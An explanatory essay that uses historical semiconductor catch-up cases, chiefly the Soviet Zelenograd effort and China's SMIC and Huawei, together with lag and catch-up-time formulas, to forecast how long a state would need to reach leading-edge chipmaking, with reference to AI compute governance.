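# Historical catch-up times in semiconductor manufacturing as a guide to forecasting

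## Chip manufacturing, technology gaps and forecasting from precedent

Only a few firms can manufacture the most advanced computer chips, and most countries that wanted such an industry started years behind the leader at the time. Japan caught up in memory chips, and South Korea and Taiwan caught up later. The Soviet Union did not, and China has been trying on and off since 1956. Forecasters use these histories to estimate how long a determined state would need to catch up today. The estimates matter to AI policy because AI systems run on advanced chips, and several schemes for controlling AI development assume that the number of chipmakers will stay small.

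### Making a chip

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon carrying many transistors (tiny electronic switches) and the wires that connect them. Manufacturers build chips in layers on a wafer, a thin polished disc of silicon that holds dozens to thousands of chips. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023), an explainer from the Dutch machine maker ASML, describes the cycle. The factory lays down a thin film of material (deposition) and coats it with photoresist, a chemical that changes when light strikes it. A lithography machine then shines light through a patterned plate, the mask, to print the circuit's pattern in the resist. Developing washes away part of the resist, and etching removes the material that the resist no longer covers. The factory then fires ions of elements such as boron or phosphorus into chosen regions of the silicon to adjust how well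 they conduct (doping). It removes the leftover resist and repeats the cycle for the next layer. After the last layer, the factory tests every chip on the wafer with probes, saws the chips apart, and packages the ones that work.

A modern chip has dozens of layers, and according to Li, making one takes thousands of steps and often more than three months. Chips used to take far fewer steps. In *Electronics Technology*, the US Office of Technology Assessment (1983) reported forty or more for the densest chips of the time.

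Because the steps come in sequence, small failure rates compound. Suppose a process has 300 steps and a chip survives each one with a probability of 99.9%. The share of good chips, which the industry calls the yield, is 0.999^300, or about 74%. At 99% per step it is 0.99^300, or about 5%. A follower who is less than one percentage point worse at every step therefore gets one good chip for every fifteen the leader gets. This calculation is simplified, since real defects cluster and most of them start in lithography, where a speck of dust can ruin a pattern. But it explains much of why a laboratory can show a working sample years before a factory can sell one at a profit.

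Yield, the share of chips that work, also takes time to build. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, perhaps a fraction of a percent of a new chip's output worked when production began in the early 1980s. Firms seldom sold a chip in quantity until its yield reached about 10%, which could take a year of production, and a mature product could get well past 50%. Costs fell by about 28%, on average, each time cumulative output doubled. Firms counted on that fall and often priced a new chip below what it first cost to make. A latecomer therefore has to match the prices of experienced producers while its own yields are still low.

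### Why a design is not enough

An engineer can strip a rival's chip layer by layer and recover its layout, but the finished chip doesn't show the furnace times, gas mixtures or many small corrections that raised the yield. In 1983 even the leading firms could not derive these from theory. The Office of Technology Assessment described the physics and chemistry of many steps as poorly understood, so firms controlled their processes through trial and accumulated experience, and one company might be able to manufacture a design that another could not.

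Tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing the work and which documents do not fully convey, has complicated the effort to move chip production from Taiwan to the United States. DevelopSense's *Tacit Knowledge Transfer Makes the News* (2023) summarises a Guardian article by John Naughton, according to which documentation alone works poorly there and what matters most is having people in the same place, watching how others solve problems. Better evidence than this second-hand account comes from China's government-backed project to build its own advanced lithography machine. People inside the project said that their prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without former ASML employees, as quoted in the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (2026). Tacit knowledge slows copying, but people take it with them when they change employers.

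### Memory, logic and the names of generations

Logic chips carry out computations and memory chips store data. AI processors need both, with logic at the centre and stacks of fast memory (high-bandwidth memory, or HBM) beside it. The standard working memory of computers is dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), which stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell of one transistor and one capacitor. A DRAM chip consists mostly of copies of this cell, so its capacity in bits is a fair measure of how advanced it is. Logic chips have no comparable measure because their layouts vary with their purpose.

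Each DRAM generation usually had four times the capacity of the one before: 1K (1,024 bits), 4K, 16K, 64K, 256K. Finer manufacturing made this possible. The 16K chips designed in the early to mid-1970s followed 5-micrometre design rules, which roughly set the width of the lines on the chip. The 64K chip, which went into mass production in the late 1970s, needed 3 micrometres, and the 256K chip, in pilot production in 1983, needed 1.5 to 2. The time between two countries' first production of the same generation is the most convenient measure of the gap between them for the period before about 2000.

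The industry divides logic chip manufacturing into generations called nodes, each labelled with a length such as 28 nm or 7 nm (a nanometre is a thousandth of a micrometre). The label once matched a real dimension on the chip but no longer does, and two firms' "7 nm" processes can differ, so node names are safer to read as a ranking than as a measurement. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes almost all advanced logic chips, mostly to other firms' designs, began 7 nm production in 2018 and now produces at 2 nm. China's most advanced node is 7 nm, according to the AI Futures Project.

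### Lithography from contact printing to EUV

The minimum size of a chip's features depends above all on lithography, the printing of the pattern with light. Later lithography machines printed finer lines but cost more, as prices listed by the Office of Technology Assessment in 1983 show. A contact printer, which lays the mask directly on the wafer, cost $15,000 and printed lines about 10 micrometres wide. Projection machines, which cast the mask's image through optics, cost $240,000 and reached 2 to 5 micrometres. Steppers, which print one small area, move the wafer and print again, cost $480,000 and reached 1 to 2 micrometres.

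Since then much of the progress has come from the light itself. The finest line a machine can print in a dense pattern is roughly

k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength, NA (the numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k is a factor for the quality of the process, which cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure. Toolmakers first shortened the wavelength, from 365 nm to the deep ultraviolet (DUV) at 248 and then 193 nm. Immersion DUV keeps the 193 nm light but puts a layer of pure water between lens and wafer, which raises the aperture to about 1.35. With those numbers the formula bottoms out near 36 nm.

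Multipatterning gets below that limit by splitting a pattern too fine for one exposure into two or more coarser patterns and forming them one after another on the same layer. It lets immersion DUV machines make chips down to the 7 nm node, but it adds steps, each of which can fail.

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machines operate in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Only ASML sells these machines, which took decades to develop. Each one has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on about 5,100 suppliers.

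Well-informed people have misjudged this sequence before. In 1983 the Office of Technology Assessment said that deep ultraviolet light could not print lines much below a micrometre, and that X-ray lithography was likely to become a production tool. Factories now use deep ultraviolet light to print lines more than twenty times finer than that, and X-ray lithography never became the dominant method.

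### Why AI policy asks the question

In 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, blocked the shipment of an EUV machine to a Chinese buyer, and export controls have kept all such machines out of China since, according to the AI Futures Project. The controls are still widening. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that a US rule of November 2026 requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, on the grounds that the chips might end up in China. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026) reports that the Dutch government is resisting the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress that would restrict immersion DUV machines and the servicing of those China already has. How long equipment controls delay China depends on how fast it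 can learn to build the machines and run the factories itself.

Proposals for international agreements on AI rely on the same scarcity. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) describe a regime that would track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. They think it is feasible because TSMC makes almost all advanced logic, three firms make HBM and ASML alone makes EUV machines. In the worst case, they write, governments could halt production. They also judge that nobody can build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because it would have to be too large and complex, and that this will probably remain true in the coming years.

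A country could also build up its chip industry openly. One worry in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is that a state could join the agreement, build a chip supply chain and then withdraw. Inspectors might see every step, but the protection would come from the number of years the supply chain takes to build.

### The outside view and the choice of cases

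The usual method for forecasting from precedent goes back to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In the 1970s Kahneman led a team that was writing a school textbook on decision making. After about a year, the members privately wrote down how much longer they would need, and their answers centred on two years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared from the same stage. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The book took eight. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman calls the accuracy of the forecast based on other teams a fluke, and one anecdote is weak evidence. But the two-year estimate was far too low, and the expert had shared it despite knowing how other teams had fared.

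The team had taken the inside view by extrapolating from their own plan. The outside view starts from how similar cases went and adjusts from there. The similar cases form a reference class, and their typical outcome, or how often it occurs, is the base rate. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, explained why plans tend to run late. A building opens on time only if nothing goes wrong, such as a strike, a late delivery or freak weather. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large, by the same arithmetic that applies to chip yield.

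Their remedy has five steps. The forecaster picks a reference class, works out the spread of outcomes in it, makes an intuitive estimate for the case at hand, judges how predictable such cases are, and then pulls the estimate towards the class average:

corrected estimate = average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − average)

Here ρ is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes, from 0 for pure guesswork to 1 for perfect foresight. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, books of its kind sell 4,000 on average, and ρ is 0.6. The corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800. If ρ were 0, the editor should predict 4,000. They suggested the procedure to improve practice and said that nobody had evaluated it systematically.

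A reference class is easy to find for a book but harder to find for a chip industry, which belongs to many classes at once. China's present effort is an attempt by a state to catch up in semiconductors, an attempt to catch up under embargo, an East Asian industrial policy and a very large engineering project. Each class has its own base rate, and no general rule picks the right one. Kahneman and Tversky recognized that a broad class gives a better estimate of the spread of outcomes but mixes cases that have little in common, while a narrow class contains more similar cases but may have too few to show the range of possible outcomes. EUV lithography is the extreme example of a narrow class, because ASML is the only firm that has ever brought it to market.

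Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, distinguishes reference classes, which need a decent sample of closely similar cases, from analogies, which can still be useful but deserve less trust. By that standard, a handful of national chip industries is closer to an analogy. The cases also differ in ways that affect the speed of catching up. The Office of Technology Assessment put the cost of entering the industry at $5 million to $10 million in the early 1970s and about $50 million by 1983. A single leading-edge factory can now cost over $30 billion, according to ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024). South Korea and Taiwan could also buy the best machines of their day. And a forecaster who counts only the countries that succeeded will learn how long success took them, but not how often such attempts fail. In Kahneman's example of textbook projects, 40% failed.

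## How a gap and a catch-up time are measured

Comparing one country's chip industry with another's takes a common unit, and the usual one is years. A follower's lag is the number of years since the leader first did what the follower can do now:

L(t) = t − a(t)

Here t is the present date and a(t) is the date when the leader first reached the follower's present level. TSMC began 7 nm production in 2018. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, began mass production with a comparable process in 2023, so its lag that year was 2023 − 2018 = 5 years. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan National Science Council believes China is 10 years behind TSMC* gives the same figure. The method works for anything that grows over time. In a working paper for the OECD, Sicherl (2011) calls it time distance and describes it as comparing the dates on which two countries reached a chosen level.

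A lag measures how far behind a follower is at a given time. A follower with a five-year lag may take more or less than five years to catch up, depending on how fast it advances.

### Reaching today's level and drawing level

Let r be the number of years of the leader's progress that the follower covers per calendar year. If the follower needs four years to cover ground that took the leader five, r is 5/4, or 1.25.

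Suppose the follower wants to reach the level the leader has today. It has L leader-years of ground to cover and covers r of them each year, so it needs

L / r years.

Drawing level with a leader that keeps moving takes longer. Each year the follower advances by r leader-years and the leader by one, so the gap shrinks by only r − 1 and closes after

L / (r − 1) years,

provided that r is greater than 1. If r is exactly 1 the gap never changes, and if r is less than 1 it grows.

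With a lag of five years and r = 1.25, the follower reaches the leader's present level in 5/1.25 = 4 years and draws level in 5/0.25 = 20. In year four it has the technology that was at the frontier when the clock started, and it is still four years behind. Other values of r, again with a lag of five years, give these results:

| r | Years to reach the leader's present level | Years to draw level with a moving leader |
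|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.3 | never |
| 1.0 | 5 | never |
| 1.1 | 4.5 | 50 |
| 1.25 | 4 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 3.3 | 10 |

As r rises from 1.1 to 1.5, the time to reach today's level hardly changes, but the time to reach parity falls from 50 years to 10. A forecast of parity therefore depends on exactly how far r is above 1, and three or four chip generations are too few to measure that precisely. An r above 1 is possible, since Samsung's lags in memory chips shrank from one generation to the next.

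The formula for drawing level also assumes that the leader keeps its old pace. If s is the leader's future speed as a fraction of its past speed, and r is still measured relative to that past speed, the time to draw level is L/(r − s). In the example, a leader that slows to half speed loses its lead after 5/(1.25 − 0.5) = 6.7 years instead of 20. If the leader stops altogether, the follower draws level in four years, because it only has to reach the leader's current level.

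A slowdown of this kind appears late in the measured lag. For the first four years the follower is repeating progress that the leader made at full speed, and the lag falls only from five years to four. The follower then reaches the progress that the leader made slowly, and the remaining four years of lag disappear in 2.7 years. A straight-line forecast from the first four years would have put parity in year 20 instead of year 6.7.

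### Finish lines

Measuring a catch-up time also requires an end point. Five are in common use, listed here in roughly the order a programme reaches them.

1. Working sample: a laboratory or pilot line makes at least one chip that functions, at any cost and any yield.
2. First delivery: a customer gets the chip, usually inside a product on sale.
3. Volume production at competitive yield: the factory makes the chip in quantity, and enough of each wafer works for the firm to match the leader's price without subsidy.
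4. Market lead: the country's firms sell more of that kind of chip than any other country's.
5. Production without foreign tools: the factories could keep going if every foreign supplier of machines, parts and service withdrew.

The order can change. South Korea and Taiwan led their markets using imported machines, whereas a country under embargo may have to build its own machines before it can produce in volume. First delivery also doesn't prove that a country can make the whole product. According to the research group Epoch AI, a teardown of Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025 found logic made by TSMC and memory from South Korean firms.

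### Start dates

Take an invented country that opens a semiconductor research institute in 1990, adopts a national chip plan in 1998 and breaks ground on a factory in 2002. The factory produces a working sample in 2004, makes its first delivery in 2006 and reaches a competitive yield in 2009. The country's firms lead the market in 2016, and by 2024 they can manufacture without foreign tools. The catch-up times, in years, are:

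| Finish line | From the institute (1990) | From the plan (1998) | From the factory (2002) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working sample | 14 | 6 | 2 |
| First delivery | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Competitive volume production | 19 | 11 | 7 |
| Market lead | 26 | 18 | 14 |
| No foreign tools | 34 | 26 | 22 |

Every number in the table is correct, so this country caught up in two years, or in thirty-four.

The start date is harder to choose, because people usually pick it after they know the outcome. They then date a success from the effort that worked and leave out the failed attempts before it. China's catch-up could be timed from 1956, from 2014 (when a national strategy called for $150 billion of investment), or from October 2022 (when the United States restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment). ITIF's report gives the 2014 and 2022 dates. A precedent is useful only if it is timed from an event that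 also has a date in the new case. The forecaster should also say what the follower could already do on that date, since a country with working 28 nm factories has a head start on one with none.

A lag also depends on the milestone used, which must be the same for the leader and the follower. If the leader in the invented example made its own sample in 2000 and reached volume production in 2003, the follower is four years behind by samples (2004 against 2000) and six by volume production (2009 against 2003). A company could claim a gap of one year in a press release by comparing the follower's 2004 sample with the leader's 2003 volume production.

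### Why estimates for the same year disagree

In 2024, published estimates of China's lag in chipmaking ranged from three years to more than ten. The three-year estimate came from Hiroharu Shimizu, head of the Tokyo teardown firm TechanaLye. He compared a Huawei phone chip that SMIC had made at 7 nm with one that TSMC had made at 5 nm for Huawei's 2021 phone. KrASIA's *China's chip capabilities just three years behind TSMC, teardown shows* reports that the two were similar in area (118 and 108 square millimetres) and performance. The estimate was based only on performance, not yield. It also doesn't separate the quality of SMIC's manufacturing from the skill of Huawei's designers, who can make up for some of the weakness in a manufacturing process.

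ITIF put China's lag in volume production of advanced logic at about five years, and its lag in chip design at perhaps two. Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, put the whole industry's lag at ten years. Wu Cheng-wen, the head of Taiwan's National Science Council, thought the gap might exceed ten years, because TSMC was moving to 2 nm while its Chinese rival could barely produce 7 nm. TSMC took about seven years to go from 7 nm to 2 nm, so Wu's figure makes more sense as a guess at how long China will need to catch up than as a lag.

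Estimates of the Soviet lag also conflict, but the clearest example of conflicting estimates is a single Chinese chip, the Kirin 9030, which SMIC makes for Huawei's phones on its newest process, N+3. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports a teardown of the chip. Its finest wires are 32.5 nm apart, compared with 36 nm in Intel's latest laptop processors, so China is ahead by that measure. By transistor density, N+3 is slightly better than TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process several generations old (113 million transistors per square millimetre against 108 million). The phone chip performs about as well as the best Android phones of three years earlier. The main core of Apple's M1 processor, from 2020, is 57% faster than Huawei's best core at similar power, which makes the lag in processor speed more than five years. The lag in cost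 must be longer than the lag in density, because SMIC needs more patterning steps than TSMC did to reach the same density.

Node names also make a gap harder to measure. Analysts expected N+3 to be equivalent to 5 nm before it appeared. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* reports that TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to analyze them, examined one and found that N+3 "still scales significantly worse" than commercial 5 nm processes. Calling the process 5 nm instead of 7 nm would have reduced China's measured lag by one node without any change in manufacturing.

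Bits per chip are a cleaner but imperfect measure for memory. STEEL Team and colleagues found memory from both Samsung and CXMT, China's largest memory maker, in the 16 GB version of the same phone, so the two firms are level in capacity per package. But CXMT's process roughly matches, in bits per square millimetre, the generation before the one Samsung has shipped in volume since 2022, which puts CXMT more than three years behind.

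The size of the gap also depends on whether it is measured by output or by price. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia, the American market leader, 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so their combined computing power comes to less than 4% of Nvidia's. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts the lag at about four years for both performance and production. For performance, it notes that Huawei's best chip does about half the arithmetic of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. By the strict definition, that makes four years a minimum, since Nvidia must have passed half the H100's level before reaching the full level. But if Huawei's chip sells for about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, a dollar buys the same memory bandwidth from either company, and by that measure there is no lag.

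The performance gap can also widen while the lag in years stays the same. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, while the ratio of Nvidia's speed on paper to Huawei's grows from about 7 in 2026 to 17.5 in 2027. If the leader improves by a factor g each year, a lag of L years means a ratio of g^L. With a four-year lag, a ratio of 7 implies that the leader improved by about 63% a year, and a ratio of 17.5 implies that it roughly doubled every year. The ratio is more useful than the lag for estimating how much computing power a country will have.

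Huawei's forecast shows how much the choice of measure can matter. In May 2026, Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) put the gap at about five years. Huawei said that month that its chips would match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031. TSMC plans to have such a process in production by 2029, so the lag would fall to two or three years. However, Huawei intends to reach that density by stacking layers of transistors and counting all of them per unit of package area. STEEL Team and colleagues applied the same count to an AMD chip due in 2026 and got 460 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with Huawei's 2031 target of 295 million. By this count, the leaders are already well past Huawei's target, and Huawei would still be at least five years behind when it met that target.

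### Would Huawei draw level by 2031?

A projection from June 2025 puts the formulas to use. Hutcheson (2025), in *Huawei announces 5nm*, a column for TechInsights, wrote that Huawei would catch up with the West by 2031 if it kept gaining one quarter of a year per node. Hutcheson had Huawei taking seven quarters over each node. A gain of one quarter therefore assumes a leader that takes eight, or two years, and

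r = 8/7 ≈ 1.14.

The time to draw level is L/(8/7 − 1), or 7L, so each year of lag takes seven years to remove. TechInsights had measured SMIC's lag at four years in 2023. A lag of that size would take 28 years to remove, which puts parity around 2053. To reach parity by the end of 2031, Huawei would have had to start less than one year behind.

The 2031 date might refer to the level the West had in 2025, but Huawei would reach that level earlier, around the end of 2028, because covering a four-year lag at this speed takes 4/(8/7) = 3.5 years. Parity with the leader in 2031 is possible only if the leader slows to about half its assumed pace. A follower four years behind a leader with a two-year cadence is two nodes behind. In the six years to mid-2031, at seven quarters per node, Huawei would complete about 3.4 nodes. For Huawei to catch up, the leader could complete only 1.4 nodes in that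 time, taking more than four years for each instead of two.

The leader has slowed a little. TSMC reached 7 nm in 2018 and scheduled 2 nm, which Quartz counts as three generations ahead of Huawei, for 2025. That is a node every 28 months, or 9.3 quarters. Using this pace instead of eight quarters adds four months per node, which raises r to 1.33 and cuts the time to draw level by 16 years, from 28 to 12, moving the date to 2037.

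All of this assumes that Huawei advanced a node in seven quarters, which turned out to be wrong. Hutcheson was writing after reports that a new Huawei laptop contained a 5 nm chip. The laptop went on sale in May 2025, exactly seven quarters after SMIC's 7 nm process first appeared in a phone. Three weeks after the column, TechInsights' *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025) reported that the chip was made with that same 7 nm process, so Huawei had not advanced a node. A later column in the same series, TechInsights' *Can't forecast?*, put SMIC four years behind the leader in 2023 and six years behind by 2026. On those figures, SMIC moved from the leader's 2019 level to its 2020 level in three years, an r of about one third.

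That figure is probably too low. A follower's lag grows by a year every year between new processes and drops only when the next one ships. The four-year figure dates from just after a launch, but the six-year figure dates from some months after N+3 went on sale in late 2025. Measured from launch to launch, the lag rose from four years to somewhat over five, so r was still below 1. In a 2024 remark quoted by ITIF, Hutcheson said that Chinese firms were two generations behind, as they had been five and ten years earlier. That constant gap implies an r of 1, at which a follower never catches up.

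Hutcheson did give two reasons to expect a faster r: copying a known solution costs less and takes less time than inventing one, and research money buys more in China than in the West. But the advantage of copying shrinks as the follower gets close, because less is left to copy, so a rate measured from far behind will tend to overstate how fast the last few years of lag disappear. SMIC also faces harder steps from here. STEEL Team and colleagues expect the process after N+3 to take longer and cost more than N+3 did, because without EUV more of its layers would need four-fold patterning.

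## The Soviet Union: copying chips under an embargo

The Soviet Union set out in 1962 to match American chipmaking, and it was still behind when it dissolved in 1991. Throughout that period, Western governments tried to stop it from buying advanced chips and chipmaking machines, much as they now do with China. Sources disagree widely about how far behind it was, with estimates for the mid-1970s ranging from one year to twelve.

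### Zelenograd

Around 1960 Alexander Shokin, the official in charge of Soviet electronics, wanted a separate industry for integrated circuits. *The Zelenograd Center of Microelectronics*, by Malashevich and Malashevich, describes how he got one, and is partly an insider's account because Boris Malashevich is a veteran of that industry. Shokin sent specialists to the United States in 1959 to study silicon technology. In May 1962 he got the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to visit a Leningrad design bureau that had built a tiny radio and a small control computer. Shokin had the bureau rehearse the day before, and the visit went well. On 8 August 1962 the party and government signed a decree creating a Centre of Microelectronics in a new town outside Moscow, where builders had put up a lot of housing but almost no industry. The town was named Zelenograd in 1963.

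The planners wanted everything a chip industry needs in one place, Zelenograd. The decree provided for five research institutes and three experimental plants, and most of the institutes that opened over the next few years had a plant of their own. One institute and its plant developed production machines, and another pair developed special materials. The plants Angstrem and Mikron, each with its own institute, made chips. Once a plant had a process working, it was supposed to hand the process over to large factories elsewhere in the country for mass production. By 1966 Zelenograd was making 15 kinds of special material and 20 types of equipment. By early 1971 it employed 12,800 people. In 1976 the state built a larger organisation around it, with 39 enterprises in several cities and almost 80,000 employees.

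The head of the Leningrad bureau, Filipp Staros, was an American. Kuchment, in *The American connection to Soviet microelectronics*, identified him in the 1980s as Alfred Sarant, a communist engineer who left the United States in 1950 after FBI agents questioned him about espionage. Some of Staros's former colleagues called him the father of Soviet microelectronics. Malashevich and Malashevich think this is a myth and describe him as one contributor among many, who took offence when he didn't become director and then stayed away. He left America eight years before anyone built an integrated circuit, so he can't have brought knowledge of how to make one. But in 1963 his bureau gave Zelenograd four thin-film deposition machines it had designed. The director who received them estimated that waiting for Zelenograd's own machine builders would have meant a delay of two or three years.

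### Copying the SN-51

Texas Instruments announced the SN-51, a family of simple logic chips, in October 1961 and began mass production in 1962. CPU Shack's *Soviet's First Planar Integrated Circuits*, an article on a website about the history of processors, describes how Soviet engineers copied six of these chips. It quotes a story from Chris Miller's book *Chip War*, in which the physicist Boris Malin came home from a year of study in Pennsylvania with an SN-51 in his luggage. Shokin ordered Malin and his colleagues to copy it exactly within three months. They did the work at a Moscow institute, NII-35, rather than in Zelenograd.

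The engineers opened the sealed package, copied the pattern of transistors and resistors, and examined the structure of each region under a microscope. Then they turned the results into working drawings and process documents. These steps were the easy part of copying a chip, and they showed the engineers only what it looked like.

To make a chip, the institute needed the planar process, in which a factory forms all the transistors in the flat surface of a silicon wafer and joins them with a printed layer of metal. The process took more than 300 operations, and the institute had to learn each one from scratch. In effect, it was trying to work out from a finished chip how the factory had made it. A team of 250 people put most of their effort into lithography fine enough to print the pattern. They also had to build their own machines, including automatic units for washing wafers, applying photoresist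 and growing oxide layers.

Malin's group took from 1962 to 1965 to organise pilot production. A factory at Fryazino, near Moscow, started preparing for mass production in 1967 but was not fully under way until 1969, seven years after Texas Instruments. The order had allowed three months. By 1970 several other Soviet factories had mastered a much more useful type of chip, but Fryazino kept making its copies until 1991.

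The seven-year lag is for one product, and other comparisons from the same decade can give very different figures. Malashevich (2023), in *Начала микроэлектроники* ("The Beginnings of Microelectronics"), argues that there was no lag at the start, because a factory in Riga began series production of a germanium chip in 1962, the same year as Texas Instruments and Fairchild. The factory made about 15,000 that year. But its technology was a dead end, and the Soviet Union, like everyone else, switched to Fairchild's planar silicon process. Mikron began series production of planar chips in 1965, three years after Fairchild.

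In early 1965, analysts at a Zelenograd institute wrote that Soviet work on microelectronics had begun ten years later than work abroad, and later authors repeated the number. Malashevich (2023), in *Две ошибки на заре микроэлектроники* ("Two Mistakes at the Dawn of Microelectronics"), correctly points out that the analysts dated the foreign work from 1950, eight years before the first integrated circuit. Of the four figures for the lag (zero, three, seven and ten years), three years is the most useful because it compares the same technology at the same milestone. It may still slightly understate the lag, because Mikron was an experimental plant.

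### The embargo and the ways round it

The United States and its allies coordinated their restrictions through CoCom, a committee that agreed on what its members would not sell to communist countries. Malashevich and Malashevich say it had seventeen member countries and describe a 250-page document of restrictions covering measuring instruments, materials and precision machines as well as chips. They write that Soviet industry had to make everything itself. The intelligence services obtained some Western products, but only in tiny quantities, enough to examine. Engineers could seldom copy them exactly because Soviet materials and equipment were different.

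The American government thought much more was getting through. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) describes two Soviet acquisition programmes. The Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated weapons development, ran one to collect single items for study and copying, such as documents, samples and test instruments. Twelve industrial ministries submitted requests. In the late 1970s the commission set aside about half a billion roubles a year to meet them, or roughly $1.4 billion at 1980 purchasing power, and it met about a third of the requests each year.

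The Ministry of Foreign Trade and the intelligence services ran a separate programme to buy production machinery in bulk, largely through middlemen in other countries, and put it straight into factories. Between the early 1970s and the early 1980s, the programme brought in more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment, some of which the export controls didn't cover. In one year of the early 1970s, its purchases included 30 machines for growing silicon crystals, 99 furnaces for doping wafers and ten mask aligners, an early kind of lithography machine. Soviet buyers could also legally import electronics-grade silicon until 1980, and they bought hundreds of tons.

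Both accounts come from interested parties. The Pentagon was arguing for tighter controls, and Malashevich was defending his own industry's record. The accounts are also partly compatible. Over a decade, 2,500 machines comes to about 250 a year for the whole country, so an engineer whose plant received few or none could honestly remember having to build everything. But the embargo was clearly incomplete, so the Soviet lag shows how a country fared while some foreign equipment was still getting through.

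### Four estimates of the lag

Malashevich and Malashevich put Zelenograd zero to three years behind the best foreign work from 1964 to 1980. Their main evidence is the release dates of DRAM chips. Intel released a 4K chip in 1974, and Angstrem followed in 1975. Intel's 16K chip came out in 1977 and Angstrem's at the beginning of 1978. Both firms released 64K chips in 1979.

The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) estimated a longer lag in *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), of three to five years for memory chips and four to six for microprocessors, measured by the first delivery of equivalent civilian products. The CIA thought the American lead would be at least several years longer if production and quality were also counted. Six months later, the Office of the Secretary of Defense wrote that the overall Western lead in microelectronics had fallen from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to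 4–6 years. The CIA's *Advancing Soviet Technologies* (1987) puts the United States at least three to four years ahead in series production.

| Source | Date of the lag | Years behind | What the estimate compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malashevich and Malashevich | 1964–1980 | 0–3 | New chips from Zelenograd and the best foreign ones |
| Office of the Secretary of Defense | mid-1970s | 10–12 | Microelectronics overall |
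| CIA | late 1984 | 3–5 (memory), 4–6 (microprocessors) | First deliveries |
| CIA | late 1984 | at least several more | Memory, allowing for production and quality |
| Office of the Secretary of Defense | 1985 | 4–6 | Microelectronics overall |
| CIA | 1987 | at least 3–4 | Series production |

Much of the disagreement about the lag comes from which milestone counts as catching up. For example, Malashevich and Malashevich say that Angstrem produced a 64K chip in 1979, which makes the lag zero. The CIA thought the Soviet Union probably had one in sample production by the early 1980s, and in 1987 it reported that Soviet factories were still working hard to raise their low yields on the chip. These accounts are consistent if Angstrem had a working sample in 1979 and no Soviet factory had reached a competitive yield eight years later. Malashevich and Malashevich themselves say that the industry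 was far behind in volume.

The mid-1970s are harder to explain, because the Soviet lag was one year for the 4K chip but 10–12 years overall. The CIA's *Progress in the Production of Semiconductors in the USSR and Eastern Europe* (1974) estimates that Soviet factories made about 45 million single-piece chips in 1972, most of them simple, and 40 million hybrids, which combine separately made parts on one base. Most of the hybrids were of a type that American firms had used in the early 1960s. A large part of Soviet output was therefore about ten years old in design, while the best pilot plant was about a year behind Intel. The quality was also poor. In one case the CIA heard of, builders had to take parts from three unfinished computers to get one that worked.

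The estimates also disagree about whether the lag was shrinking or growing. If it fell from about 11 years to 5 in a decade, the Soviet Union covered 16 years of Western progress in ten, an r of 1.6. That would be a very fast catch-up, which the Office of the Secretary of Defense attributes mostly to the imported machines. Malashevich and Malashevich say the lag grew from about 1980, which means an r below 1, and the CIA expected it to grow through the rest of the 1980s. The r of 1.6 deserves little weight because it depends on a starting lag that is far from the one for leading chips. Soviet factories may well have modernised quickly in those years while Zelenograd fell further behind the frontier.

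### Where production broke down

The most basic problem was low production volume. Factories in the non-communist world made more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller. That would be between 60,000 and 600,000 chips, spread over about twenty types.

Low volume makes chips expensive because it slows learning. The US Office of Technology Assessment reported that costs fell by 28% with each doubling of cumulative output. At that rate, a producer with a hundredth of the leader's cumulative output is about 6.6 doublings behind, and its costs are about nine times as high (1/0.72^6.6). With a thousandth, they are about 26 times as high. This comparison is rough and overstates the handicap, because no single Western firm made all 60 million. According to the CIA, American manufacturers also attributed much of their high yield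 to volume, which quickly exposed the steps that were ruining chips.

The shortage of capacity then damaged research. Malashevich and Malashevich write that the state never had enough money to expand the large factories, so it assigned mass production to Zelenograd's experimental plants. They write that this left the plants less and less room to try out new materials, processes and machines, and they call it the beginning of a fatal decline.

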